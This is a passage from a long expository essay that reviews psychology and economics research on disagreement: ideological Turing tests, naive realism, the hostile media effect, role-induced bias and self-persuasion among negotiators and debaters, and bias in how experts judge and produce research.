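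Harth calls this a best guess after reading many such discussions. The modest advice that follows is to ask whether an argument would make sense to someone with the other starting point, and not to expect to convert anyone. Arguments over whether a food is "safe" could stall in a similar way if one side takes the word to mean that studies have found no harm and the other takes it to mean that harm has been ruled out.

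### Why disagreement looks like bias

Lee Ross, one of the psychologists behind the 1979 death penalty experiment, and Andrew Ward developed an account of why people fail to credit opponents with reasons, which they called naive realism. *Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal* (Robinson, Keltner and colleagues, 1995) describes people as convinced that they see the world as it is. They expect any reasonable person to see it the same way, and they attribute disagreement to self-interest, ideology or some personal failing.

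Ross and Ward concluded that people enter political arguments confident that open-minded discussion will soon narrow the disagreement, but soon lose that confidence, according to You Are Not So Smart's *Transcript* of an interview with Ross. The Association for Psychological Science's *Peace in the Middle East May Be Impossible* reports a talk in which Ross said that people then decide their opponents must be biased if those opponents still disagree after hearing the truth. Someone who explains one step out of five and gets a blank stare is in the same position.

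In 1989, Robinson and colleagues, including Ross and Ward, tested how well 27 pro-choice and 25 pro-life members of campus groups could judge the views of each side. Participants read about six women who chose abortion. Three cases invited sympathy, such as a pregnancy after rape, and three invited less, such as a pregnancy that threatened a career. Participants rated their own sympathy for each woman, then guessed how typical people on each side would answer.

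The pro-choice group was more sympathetic by an average of 2.0 points, but pro-choice participants had guessed a gap of 3.3 points and pro-life participants 3.7. Both groups underestimated how sympathetic pro-life people were. Pro-choice participants also overestimated how sympathetic their own side was, so part of the error was a general belief that partisans are extreme.

A second study, about a racially charged attack in New York, supported that reading, because people with no strong politics also overestimated the difference between liberals and conservatives. In both studies, partisans thought that ideology influenced their own views less than those of their opponents, or even their allies. The samples were small and made up of students. Sherman, Nelson and Ross (2003) likewise suggest that adversaries in contentious debates may agree more than they realise.

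### Bryan Caplan's test

Not knowing what opponents say is a different kind of ignorance from exaggerating where they stand, and it is easier to test. In June 2011 the libertarian economist Bryan Caplan read an interview in which Paul Krugman, a liberal economist, said that liberals could explain conservative views but conservatives could not explain liberal ones. Caplan replied on Econlib (2011) by proposing an "ideological Turing Test" to settle the matter. It adapts Alan Turing's test, which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell it from a person. To pass Caplan's version, a person must state an opposing view so well that people who hold it take them for one of their own.

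Caplan proposed joining a chat room with five liberals who had social science doctorates. Liberal readers would ask questions for an hour and vote on who was the impostor. Krugman would then do the same among libertarians. Caplan bet that he would fool more people than Krugman, because economics students have to learn Krugman's worldview but can graduate without learning Caplan's. He added that a fair contest must compare similar people, such as scholars in the same field.

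Caplan also thought the test could indicate who was right. He wrote that a position is less likely to be correct if people who can explain it well still reject it. On contested topics such rejections may be weak evidence, because people's priors can lead them to reject a position they fully understand.

When Caplan's idea reached LessWrong, in a discussion also titled *The Ideological Turing Test*, commenters quickly noticed another gap in the test. An atheist trying to pass as a Christian could fail for not having a favourite Bible passage, despite understanding Christian arguments perfectly well. An atheist who invented much better arguments than most Christians use might stand out too. The test is a better measure of whether people know what the other side says than of whether they follow the reasoning, and someone can pass it while despising the people they imitate.

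### Vegans, vaccines and Brexit

Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, turned Caplan's idea into an experiment on British disputes over veganism, COVID-19 vaccines and Brexit. They recruited 600 writers, 100 from each side of each dispute. Each writer imagined chatting with someone on their own side and gave three reasons that person might offer, then did the same for someone on the other side.

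A separate group of 1,200 people then rated the arguments without knowing who had written them. Each person rated their agreement with 60 arguments on a scale from 1 to 7, and ten people from each side rated every argument. Brand and colleagues used two standards for a pass. Under the absolute standard, an imitation passed if a real supporter of the position chose "agree" or "strongly agree". Under the relative standard, it passed if the supporter rated it at least as high as the average rating for genuine arguments, rounded to the nearest point. All ratings in the table come from real supporters of the position.

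| Position argued for | Rating, genuine arguments | Rating, opponents' imitations | Imitations passing, absolute | Imitations passing, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For veganism | 6.00 | 5.81 | 71% | 71% |
| Against veganism | 4.49 | 4.46 | 32% | 71% |
| For vaccines | 5.96 | 5.21 | 54% | 54% |
| Against vaccines | 5.57 | 5.00 | 49% | 54% |
| For Brexit | 5.23 | 4.97 | 44% | 66% |
| Against Brexit | 5.12 | 4.88 | 46% | 64% |

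Supporters of a position rated imitations of their arguments slightly lower than genuine ones, but most of the differences were small. Under the relative standard, neither side of any dispute did detectably better than the other. Brand and colleagues had thought that minorities such as vegans might do better because they hear the majority's views so often, but found no sign of it. Vegans scored low under the absolute standard because the non-vegan judges were lukewarm even about genuine arguments against veganism, which they rated 4.49 on average. An imitation could therefore pass the relative standard if a non-vegan neither agreed nor disagreed with it.

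A pass rate of 54 to 71 percent is better than it may sound, because the relative standard is close to the average for genuine arguments, and many of those would fail it too. Brand and colleagues leave open whether the rates are surprisingly high or surprisingly low.

The researchers' editing helped the imitators. They cut the sarcastic or insulting remarks that many imitators had added, along with any sign that the writer was speaking of someone else. One reason for refusing a vaccine was originally a remark about "idiots" who think they will become magnetic, but raters saw a version edited to read as a sincere first-person belief.

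Those insults show that someone can know an opponent's reasons and have no respect for them. Brand and colleagues also asked the writers on Brexit and veganism what they thought of their opponents, and found that those who passed were less hostile. On Brexit, 41 percent of those who passed rejected the idea that their opponents were ignorant, compared with 38 percent of those who failed. On veganism, 70 percent of those who passed the absolute standard denied that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44 percent of those who failed it. Under the relative standard, the figures were 58 and 56 percent. Most of the 26-point gap probably arose because non-vegans passed the absolute standard far more often than vegans did.

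Writers who said they often read about the topic, or often discussed it with people who disagreed, were no more likely to pass than other writers. When the topic was veganism, these writers were less likely to pass the absolute standard, perhaps because vegans talk about veganism more and also had less enthusiastic judges.

### Democrats, Republicans, hawks and doves

In 2019, the psychologist Adam Mastroianni and two colleagues, Jason Dana and Kris Nichols, tested whether American partisans could pass as members of the other party. Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes how 902 people each wrote at least 100 words beginning "I'm a Republican because" or "I'm a Democrat because". The researchers chose the prompt at random, so about half the writers had to pretend, and offered a bonus to anyone who convinced most of their readers.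 Another 746 partisans each read 16 statements and earned money for telling the real ones from the fakes.

Readers did no better than chance at telling genuine statements from fakes, even when the statements were presented as coming from their own party, and their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. Committed partisans wrote fakes as convincing as those of moderates. If strong views stopped people from knowing what the other side says, the committed partisans' fakes should have been less convincing.

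A statistical model told real statements from fake ones about 70 percent of the time, so the statements did differ. Readers missed the difference partly because they accepted too many statements as real. A short paragraph is also an easier test than Caplan's, in which judges could ask questions for an hour. Someone who can write 100 plausible words might be unable to answer follow-up questions.

An older study found some exaggeration. In 1972 Robyn Dawes and two colleagues asked students who supported the Vietnam War ("hawks") and students who opposed it ("doves") to write statements that a typical hawk and a typical dove on campus would endorse. Other hawks and doves then accepted or rejected the statements attributed to their own side. The psychologist Clark McCauley, whom Econlib (2013) quotes, gives the number they rejected as too extreme:

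| | Written by own side | Written by the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk statements that hawks rejected | 11 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| Dove statements that doves rejected | 8 of 40 | 9 of 40 |

Doves overstated how extreme hawks were by five statements in forty, while hawks barely overstated the views of doves. McCauley called the exaggeration "neither large nor consistent". Hawks also rejected more than a quarter of the statements that fellow hawks had written for them, which fits Robinson and colleagues' finding that partisans misjudge their own side too. Dawes and colleagues suggested that people may find moderate views harder to remember, or may exaggerate because an extreme opponent is easier to dismiss.

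People may know less about the facts that favour the other side than about its slogans. *Political polarization* reports a survey in Hong Kong about news stories that favoured either the government's supporters or the democracy movement. Each camp had heard of about 95 percent of the stories that favoured it and a little over 70 percent of those that favoured the other. Each called about 70 percent of its own stories "common knowledge", but government supporters said this of only 39 percent of the pro-democracy stories, and democracy supporters said it of only 29 percent of the pro-government ones. The survey relied on people's own reports of what they had heard. Someone who wrongly assumes that the other side knows a damaging fact can easily conclude that it is unmoved because it does not care.

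### Arguing as an opponent

If people mainly struggle to credit their opponents with reasons, practice at arguing the opponents' side might help. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, tested this with 203 students at an American university, on subjects such as abortion and public health mandates. Each debate paired two students who privately held the same view, and one of them had to argue against it. They prepared for 25 minutes and then debated for 25 minutes by anonymous chat. Other students judged who had the best argument and who was pretending, and the main bonus went to those who seemed both persuasive and sincere. Some students wrote an essay instead of debating, either for their own side or for the other.

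Students who argued for the opposing side became warmer towards people on the side they liked less. Straight after the task, about 60 percent of those who had written an opposing essay felt warmer, compared with somewhat under half of those who had debated. About two weeks later, the improvement had lasted among the debaters but faded among the essay writers. Both groups also moved towards the position they had argued for. On a five-point scale, essay writers had shifted by 0.91 points straight after the task and 0.73 at the later survey, and debaters by 0.61 and 0.50. Arguing for a position can change the arguer's beliefs, so these shifts need not reflect better understanding.

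The comparison between debating and writing is weak. The researchers held the debates in 2023 and early 2024 and the writing sessions in autumn 2024, shortly after a presidential election, so they did not assign students to the two formats at random. Only 13 students who had written opposing essays answered the later survey. Students who debated their own side also warmed somewhat, and the experiment found no clear difference between their lasting change and that of students who argued the opposite side. Part of the benefit may therefore come from having a polite, anonymous debate, whichever side a student argues.

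Students who convinced the judges they were sincere changed no more than students who didn't. Brand and colleagues similarly found a small link on Brexit between passing as an opponent and hostility toward the other side, so how well people can imitate their opponents is a poor predictor of how they feel about them.

### Seeing bias in neutral news

The clearest failures of understanding concern motives. In 1982 Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed pro-Israeli and pro-Palestinian students at Stanford the same television news reports on the massacre at the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps in Lebanon. Each group thought the reports were biased against its own side, counted more negative than positive references to that side, and expected the reports to turn neutral viewers against it. Psychologists call this the hostile media effect. Students who knew more about the events saw more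 bias.

Suspecting bias can be reasonable, since some reports give both sides equal weight when the evidence favors one. But the same report cannot be biased against both sides at once, so at least one group of students was wrong about it.

Whether people see a text as hostile to their view depends on who seems to have written it and for whom. Albert Gunther and Kathleen Schmitt gave people on both sides of the dispute over genetically modified food the same text, presented either as a newspaper article or as a student's essay. Readers thought the newspaper article was hostile to their view, but when they took the text for an essay, each side tended to think the arguments favoured its own position. Gunther has suggested that people become suspicious when a message might sway a large audience.

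*People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil* cites findings that people think those who share their views know more, and that political opponents distrust each other's facts. Opponents seemed more rational, and earned more respect, when they described a personal experience of harm. This is a problem for technical debates, where personal experience is usually poor evidence.

### What a harder test would ask

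Of the three abilities, people are weakest at crediting opponents with reasons. Robinson and colleagues' partisans thought ideology drove other people more than themselves, and Vallone's students on opposite sides each thought the same film was hostile to their own side. People mostly know what their opponents say, and this seems to be true even of people with strong views, though they somewhat exaggerate how extreme their opponents are. The experiments provide much less evidence about whether people follow their opponents' reasoning, because none of them asked anyone to reproduce an argument with several steps.

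That omission matters most on technical questions. Mastroianni suspects his writers did well because Americans constantly hear about both parties and know which side favours what. He also notes that Mike Yeomans found people bad at pretending to hold the opposing view on Obamacare, the US health-insurance law. The difference may come from the subject or from the task, since Yeomans did not ask for a statement of party loyalty. Vaccines were the most technical of the three topics in Brand and colleagues' experiment. Imitations of vaccine arguments fell furthest below the genuine ones and passed the relative standard least often, though with only three topics that could be a coincidence.

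Even the vaccine test required no immunology, since one acceptable reason for refusing a vaccine was a fear of needles, which anyone can guess. In a technical version, a supporter of permitless carry would have to explain why Parker compared those particular states and what would have shown the comparison to be unsound. To pass, the answer would have to convince criminologists who accept the study that a colleague had written it. If Yudkowsky is right about inferential distance, far fewer people would pass, because they would have to supply the steps between the evidence and the conclusion.

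## How arguing for a side changes the arguer's own beliefs

The students who debated against their own views on abortion and public health moved towards the position they had to defend. Psychologists call this self-persuasion, in which people come to believe a position because they have to argue for it. Campaigners, lobbyists and politicians make many of the claims that reach the public, and some argue for the same side for years. They may come to sincerely believe a case they first made for other reasons.

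People usually argue for what they already believe, so everyday arguments provide little evidence of how arguing for a side changes someone's beliefs. Researchers therefore assign sides at random, as in the experiment with Team Spain and Team Greece.

### A lawsuit read before or after taking a side

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer, used a lawsuit to test how taking a side affects judgment. In each pair of participants, one played a motorcyclist suing for $100,000 after a collision, and the other played the car driver being sued. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and each knew that the other had the same pages. Each guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading the file, with a small bonus for coming within $5,000, and estimated what a neutral person would consider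 a fair settlement. They then had half an hour to settle. Every five minutes without agreement cost each of them $5,000 in imaginary legal fees, or 50 cents in real money. If they never agreed, the judge's actual award of $30,560 applied.

Half the pairs learned their roles before reading the file. The other half read it and made both judgements first, then learned their roles just before negotiating. The design rests on the idea that people find it easier to interpret information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made (Autor, 2006, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*).

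People who knew their role while reading a case judged it in their own favour. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021), a study of debating competitions that also reviews earlier experiments, reports that the two sides' guesses of the judge's award were about $25,500 further apart among pairs who knew their roles than among pairs who did not. Their estimates of a fair settlement were about $26,000 further apart. Both differences are close to the judge's full award.

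Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. People who learned their roles first again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data gave most weight to the hypothesis of no effect on settlement. The bias in judgements was roughly half its original size. Hippel and Hoeppner consider the replication successful, which is a fair description of the results on judgements but overstates the evidence on settlements.

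Advocates who have nothing to gain from the case show the same bias. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) had 391 law students argue a real insider-trading case in a mock Supreme Court, in groups of one lawyer for the government, one for the defendant and one judge. Afterwards, they anonymously predicted which side would win. More than half of the government's lawyers predicted a government win, compared with fewer than a fifth of the defendant's lawyers, and the judges were in between. Most of the students had learned their role no more than 40 minutes earlier. Students who had known theirs for five days were no more biased, but they came from a different year's class, which weakens the comparison.

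Warnings did not reduce the bias. In two of the classes, Spamann reminded half of the students to now answer as neutral observers, but their predictions were as biased as everyone else's. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that telling people about the bias in the motorcycle case also had no effect. People expected their opponent to be biased but seemed to think they were immune.

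Asking people to write down the weaknesses of their own case worked much better. In an experiment with 98 business students, 35 percent of ordinary pairs failed to settle, compared with 4 percent of pairs who had listed their weaknesses. The gap between the two sides' guesses at the judge's award fell from about $21,800 to $4,700. People could evidently see the faults in their case, but did not look for them unless prompted.

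These experiments leave open whether people distort the evidence because they want to win. In Engel and Glockner's *Role Induced Bias in Court* (2014), members of the public drafted arguments for the prosecution or the defence, and their bias persisted after the role ended, when they no longer had a reason to favour either side. Spamann therefore prefers the neutral term "role-induced bias". People may simply fit the evidence into a coherent story that starts from the side they were working on.

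### Debaters with fifteen minutes to prepare

Students in a laboratory might drop the bias if they had more experience of arguing or more reason to be right. Schwardmann and colleagues (*American Economic Review*, 2022) tested this at four international debating competitions between 2019 and 2021. Their 473 debaters came from 58 countries and had more than two years' experience on average. Organisers announce a motion and randomly assign teams to propose or oppose it. The debaters have 15 minutes to prepare, without research, and then debate for about an hour. They know the assignment is random, so they have no reason to treat it as evidence about which side is right.

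The researchers surveyed debaters at the start of the tournament and just before and after each debate. They asked how likely certain factual statements were to be true, choosing statements that would help one side. For a motion regretting free movement within the European Union, one statement was that more than 35 percent of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area, Europe's zone without border checks, had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK. More accurate answers gave debaters a better chance of a cash prize.

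At the start of the tournament, before they knew their sides, proposers and opposers gave the same answers on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters proposing a motion gave facts that favoured it about 7 percentage points more credence than debaters opposing it did. The same gap would appear if each side had started at 50 percent and received evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.15 in its own favour. Being assigned a side is not evidence, so the ratio should have been 1. Debaters also became more confident in the strength of their side's case. When asked how likely the proposing side was to win most of the other debates on the same motion, which excluded the debater's own skill, proposers gave answers about 6 points higher than opposers did.

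Hearing the other side for an hour did not remove the effect. The gap in factual beliefs was 7 points before the debate and 5 points after it, a drop that could be due to chance. The gap in confidence grew by about a point at the online competitions, where the researchers measured confidence again. The debaters had listened to their opponents, since they could name an average of 3.5 arguments for the other side afterwards, up from 2.8. On the second day, after the debaters had taken part in at least one unrelated debate, four-fifths of the gap in factual beliefs remained.

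Larger prizes did not narrow the gap in factual beliefs either. At the online competitions, the researchers randomly offered €5 or €50 for each answer, and the gap was 7.5 points with the small prize and 8.1 with the large one. Debaters gave up about €2 of expected winnings on each €50 question, judging by the answers of the competition's adjudicators, who had no side to defend. Larger prizes may have reduced the gap in confidence, which was 9 points with €5 and 5 with €50, but the difference was not statistically significant.

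Experience reduced the gap in factual beliefs but not the gap in confidence. The factual gap was 4 points among debaters with more than the median number of years in debating and 10 among the rest. The adjudicators, mostly debaters themselves, predicted a factual gap of 10.5 points at the online competitions, where the actual gap was 7.8. The debating community, like Babcock's negotiators, therefore knows about self-persuasion but is still subject to it.

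The shift was modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and much smaller than in most of the laboratory experiments. It varied widely between motions, but it was larger than the effect of the debaters' own politics. Before the debate, debaters whose politics matched a motion were 4.6 points more inclined to believe the facts that favoured it. Afterwards, that gap had shrunk to 1.4 points. The exchange of arguments seems to have brought left and right closer together, but not the two teams, probably because the debate kept the teams committed to their sides while many debaters were arguing against their own politics.

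The way debaters prepared was part of the cause. On average they thought of nearly one more argument for their own side than for the other. The researchers estimate that this imbalance accounts for 14 percent of the shift in factual beliefs and 44 percent of the shift in confidence. People who have searched for only one side's arguments should expect to find more of them, but the debaters apparently did not allow for this enough when judging the case.

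### Why the order of evidence should not matter

Bayes' rule implies that the order in which people receive the same evidence should not affect what they end up believing. Kelly used this principle against dogmatists, and Little and Nunnari built a test of motivated reasoning on it. Motives are usually hard to isolate because researchers don't know how strong each person thinks the evidence is, but this test doesn't require them to know.

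The order in which a reader learns things should not affect the reader's final belief, even when one piece of information changes the meaning of another. Suppose someone with no opinion on a ballot measure reads a report that the measure is good, and the report's author is equally likely to be always right or to guess at random. The report raises the reader's belief that the measure is good from 50 to 75 percent. Learning that the author is always right then raises it to 100 percent, while learning that the author guesses returns it to 50. A reader who learns about the author before reading the report ends at the same 100 or 50 percent.

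If people filter information once they know which side they must argue, their beliefs can depend on whether they learn their side before or after reading the evidence. Suppose four facts bear on whether a measure is good. Two double the odds that it is, and two halve them. A reader who starts at 50 percent and counts all four facts stays at 50. A reader who already knows they must argue for the measure, and so dismisses one of the unfavourable facts, ends at odds of 2 to 1, or 67 percent. One who must argue against it and dismisses a favourable fact ends at 33 percent. If both learn their sides only after reading, they have already counted all four facts, and they stay at 50 percent unless they go back and judge them again.

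### Party endorsements and assigned arguments

Little and Nunnari ran two preregistered experiments, each with 1,500 American Democrats and Republicans. Both used real state ballot measures that had supporters and opponents in both parties, such as Colorado's 2024 proposal for ranked-choice voting.

In the endorsement experiment, participants said how likely they would be to vote for each of six measures. They then saw a short reason for or against the measure, and the names of two politicians who supported it and two who opposed it. Politicians from both parties had taken each side, so the researchers could truthfully show either Democrats or Republicans as the supporters. They randomised which party appeared as the supporters and whether the reason or the endorsements came first. If party loyalty distorts how people read a reason, an endorsement should have more effect when it comes before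 the reason.

In the arguing experiment, participants read four short pieces of information about each of three measures, none of it about parties, and wrote an argument for or against each one. They earned a bonus if the researchers judged their argument more persuasive than someone else's. Some learned their side before reading and others afterwards. The table shows how much more likely people said they would be to vote for a measure, in percentage points.

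| | Learned after the other information | Learned before it |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed by own party, not the other party | 12.5 | 11.7 |
| Assigned to argue for the measure, not against | 7.1 | 11.8 |

Endorsements had a large effect, more than twice that of giving a reason for the measure instead of a reason against it. But they had no more effect when they came first, and the data rule out an advantage of more than about one point. Participants showed the usual signs of bias, such as rating reasons that fitted their prior view about 10 points out of 100 more persuasive, which on its own would have looked like motivated reasoning. Since the order made no difference, a simpler explanation is that people trust their own party's judgement and doubt reasons that seem implausible to them.

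Being assigned to argue for a measure rather than against it raised support for it by 7 points when people learned their side late, and by nearly 12 when they learned it first. Some of the 7-point increase may be justified, since people may think of good reasons while writing an argument. The extra 5 points are harder to justify, because the early and late groups saw information drawn from the same pool and wrote the same kind of argument.

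Some of the extra shift came while people were reading. Participants reported their view after each piece of information, and the views of those who knew they would argue for a measure diverged by about 2 points from the views of those who knew they would argue against it. People also used helpful information more in their arguments if they knew it would be helpful when they read it. Little and Nunnari chose both analyses after seeing the data, so the evidence is only suggestive. Their planned test of memory found a difference in the expected direction, but it was small and not statistically significant.

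The two experiments are hard to compare directly. Participants read one reason after the endorsements but four pieces of information after learning their side, so a bias that acts on each item had more chances to appear in the arguing experiment. The measures were neutral, with no strong party associations, and endorsements might distort how people read reasons about more partisan issues such as abortion or guns. The test also cannot detect whether people's wishes had shaped their opinions before the experiment began.

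Research on biased beliefs in democracies has concentrated on voters, but ordinary voters mostly evaluate policies, while politicians, activists and their staff spend much of their time arguing for them. Little and Nunnari suggest that if arguing distorts judgement more than party loyalty does, the people who argue most may have the most biased beliefs. They call this speculative, and they tested no politicians. The debating competitions give the idea some support, because even practised debaters persuaded themselves. However, the most experienced debaters did so less on matters of fact, and professional politicians might learn the same restraint. Unlike debaters, politicians usually choose their side and defend it for years.

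If the inference holds for technical debates, many of the people the public hears from sincerely overrate their own case. A campaigner for permitless carry who reads every new study with the next interview in mind is like the participants who learned their side first. Such a person can, without lying, sound confident and mislead listeners who take confidence as a sign of knowledge.

### Reasoning as a tool for arguing

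The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think that one-sided reasoning follows from the function of reasoning. Their argumentative theory, published in 2011, proposes that people evolved the ability to reason mainly to persuade others and to judge others' attempts to persuade them. Imperfect Cognitions, a blog on which two of the debating study's authors discuss the theory, describes self-persuasion as a by-product of this function.

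The theory distinguishes between producing arguments and judging them. People who want to persuade gain little by looking for reasons against their own view, so they should be biased in their own favour and content with fairly weak reasons. Listeners lose out both when they are fooled and when they reject good information, so they should be more demanding about other people's arguments than about their own, but still accept strong ones.

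The theory predicts that people who reason alone, or only with those who agree with them, will collect support for what they already think and become surer of it. A politician who speaks mostly to supporters, for example, meets few objections and should grow more certain. People who disagree but share an interest in the right answer should do better together, because each will notice flaws that the others missed. Experiments on group problem-solving are the main evidence for this. In public debate, the theory predicts that speakers on each side will make one-sided cases, and that accurate claims will gain ground only if listeners hear both cases and can recognise the better one.

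Mercier and Sperber's claim about judging arguments is the harder one to defend on technical questions. Lord and colleagues' students rated other people's research by whether they liked its conclusion. Mercier and Sperber could reply that listeners have good reason to be wary of claims that clash with what they know, and that Guess and Coppock's participants did change their views in the direction of the evidence. But wariness helps only when listeners can check some of what they hear. In the experiments with chatbots and debaters, people's ratings of whether their partner had made things up were almost unrelated to how many false claims they had heard.

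Another objection is that bias seems a poor tool for persuading people. Someone who overlooks the weaknesses in a case will be unprepared when an opponent points them out, and overconfidence cost Babcock's negotiators legal fees. A defender of the theory can answer that waiting for an objection and replying to it takes less effort than foreseeing every possible one. That works in conversation, but someone writing a newspaper article or giving a television interview may have no chance to reply.

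Robert Trivers and William von Hippel propose instead that people deceive themselves so that they can deceive others more convincingly. In a 2019 experiment by Schwardmann and van der Weele, people took an intelligence test, and some then learned that they could earn money by convincing others that they had done well. Learning this made them more confident about their results, and confidence made people more persuasive. At the debating competitions, adjudicators gave slightly higher scores to debaters whose beliefs matched their assigned side, though the result was only marginally significant. Schwardmann and colleagues could not tell from their data whether debaters persuade themselves in order to persuade others or merely as a side effect of looking for arguments.

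Neither account is easy to test as a claim about evolution, because experiments on living people show how they reason but not why the ability arose. The argumentative theory's prediction about disagreement is easier to check. After well-informed opponents argued for an hour, the two assigned sides were about as far apart as before. This does not contradict the theory, because the debaters were trying to win rather than find the answer together, and the theory predicts better judgement only among people who want the right answer.

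## How experts reason about disputed questions

The debaters who ended an hour of argument as far apart as they began were trying to win. Scientists, judges and professional forecasters have more reason to look for the right answer, and years of training in how to find it. If training removed the reasoning failures found in lay people, a listener who cannot check a claim could safely follow whatever most experts conclude. Researchers have tested experts on tasks ranging from reviewing a colleague's paper to predicting events decades ahead.

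### Scientists judging other people's studies

*The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (Koehler, 1993) tested whether scientists judge a study by its result, as the students in Lord and colleagues' experiment did. Koehler gave science graduate students weak or strong beliefs about invented scientific issues, then had them evaluate research reports. He also surveyed working scientists on opposite sides of the dispute over extrasensory perception. Both groups rated reports more highly when the findings agreed with their beliefs, and among the students this effect was larger for those with stronger beliefs.

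The difference was also larger for general verdicts, such as how well a study was done, than for specific ones, such as whether the researchers had randomised properly. A reader can look up the randomisation procedure in the report. Overall quality also depends on things that don't appear in any report, such as careless measurement, so readers have more reason to judge quality by how plausible the result seems.

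Koehler argued that this pattern can be defensible under Bayes' rule, for the same reason that A and B were both right when they rated one study differently. He also gave arguments against making it a rule of scientific judgement. One danger arises if every referee at a journal resembles A, who thought a study probably sound if it supported the claim and probably unsound if it contradicted it. If the journal prints only studies its referees think are probably sound, it will print every study that supports the claim and reject every one that doesn't, whether or not the claim is true. Each referee has reasoned correctly, but readers who never see the rejected studies can't learn from the printed ones whether the claim is true.

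Reviewers also seem to prefer conclusions that suit their politics. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) describes two experiments. In one, by Abramowitz and colleagues, psychologists reviewed a manuscript about students who had occupied a campus building. The versions differed only in whether the activists had higher or lower well-being than other students, and left-leaning psychologists rated the manuscript higher when the activists had higher well-being. In the other, by Finseraas and colleagues, Norwegian researchers thought a fictitious study of majority-minority relations had a better design when its conclusion suited left-liberal views. Neither experiment shows whether participants wanted the conclusion to be true or already believed it.

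To separate the effect of a statement's source from that of its content, Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who said or what said?*, asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries how much they agreed with statements by prominent economists, and randomly varied the name attached to each one. Agreement fell when a mainstream source was replaced with a less mainstream one or no source was given. Yet 82 percent of the participants said that people should judge a statement only by its content.

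A famous name can be a reasonable cue to quality, but economists who specialise in the subject should need that cue less than others do. Specialists reacted to the names as much as everyone else, and the size of the reaction varied with the economists' own politics, so Javdani and Chang favour bias as the explanation.

### Many teams and one dataset

Experts who produce research can check some results more carefully than others. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here!*, studied this among applicants for research jobs at an international economic organisation. The applicants did a programming task with a trap in it. Those who fell into the trap were randomly given either a result that looked right or one that looked odd, and they were about 20 percent more likely to find their mistake when the result looked odd. Nobody had a political stake in the answer. In a field where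 most people expect the same result, errors that produce that result will tend to go unnoticed.

Researchers can also reach different results without making any errors. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave 161 researchers in 73 teams the same international survey data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. Eighty-three percent of the researchers had taught data analysis. They had to submit a plan before running their analysis, and all of them would be co-authors of the final paper whatever they found.

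The teams produced 1,253 estimates. A little over half were statistically indistinguishable from zero, a quarter were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, and about 17 percent were significantly positive. Some teams gave separate verdicts for two measures of immigration, so there were 89 verdicts in all. Of these, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it and 12 concluded that the data could not test it.

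Breznau and colleagues then tried to explain the spread by cataloguing 107 choices that at least three teams had made, such as which countries to include, but these accounted for only 2.6 percent of the variation in the estimates. The teams' expertise and prior views accounted for at most 1.2 percent. Teams also interpreted similar results differently, since the share of a team's tests that supported its verdict explained only about a third of the variation in verdicts. Every team could revise its analysis after seeing the others' results, but none did.

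Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, finds the result less alarming. The teams could combine several measures of immigration with six measures of support for social policy, so they were in effect testing many hypotheses and their estimates ought to vary. The study that all the teams first reproduced had mostly failed to support the hypothesis, and most of the new estimates were also close to zero. Much of the variation was also between estimates by the same team, which any single paper would have reported. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, put the share of variation between teams at 11.2 percent and point out that the teams' conclusions still differed.

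An earlier exercise of the same kind supports Engzell's first point. In it, 29 teams of analysts tested whether football referees were biased against darker-skinned players and got widely different answers. *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?* (Auspurg and Bruderl, 2021) reanalysed the data and concluded that the teams had interpreted a vague question in different ways. Once Auspurg and Bruderl stated the question precisely, the results fell within a narrow range.

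Vague questions cause confusion in public debate too. "Do permitless carry laws raise crime?" doesn't specify which crimes, which states or how long after the law. Two competent economists can answer different versions of it, and listeners will think one of them must be wrong.

### Whether researchers' politics shaped their results

Before the teams began work, Breznau and his co-organisers asked each researcher whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The 2022 paper found that the answers did not explain the results. Breznau later reanalysed the data with the economist George Borjas, and they concluded that the answers did explain the results.

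Borjas and Breznau argue that the original analysis hid the effect of researchers' politics by adjusting for each team's choice of method. If researchers who favour immigration tend to measure it in a way that yields positive estimates, comparing only teams that used the same measure will show no difference between the two political camps, because their politics affected the estimates through the choice of measure. Borjas and Breznau therefore adjusted for the teams' size, skills, experience and academic disciplines, but not for their methods.

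Thirty-one teams were classed as pro-immigration and 9 as anti-immigration. After the adjustments, the pro-immigration teams' estimates were higher by 0.085 standard deviations, about the distance from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all the estimates. Five choices, including how to measure immigration and whether to use data from every country, accounted for about two-thirds of the gap. Other participants, who had graded each team's method from a description without seeing its results, gave moderate teams the best marks and pro-immigration teams the worst.

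Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced these numbers but rejected the conclusion. They mainly objected to the adjustment for discipline, which compares teams only with others in the same category. Borjas and Breznau had used such narrow categories that four teams were each alone in one, so those teams' 80 estimates, which ran against the hypothesis, had no influence on the result. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the categories to include these teams in the comparison, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

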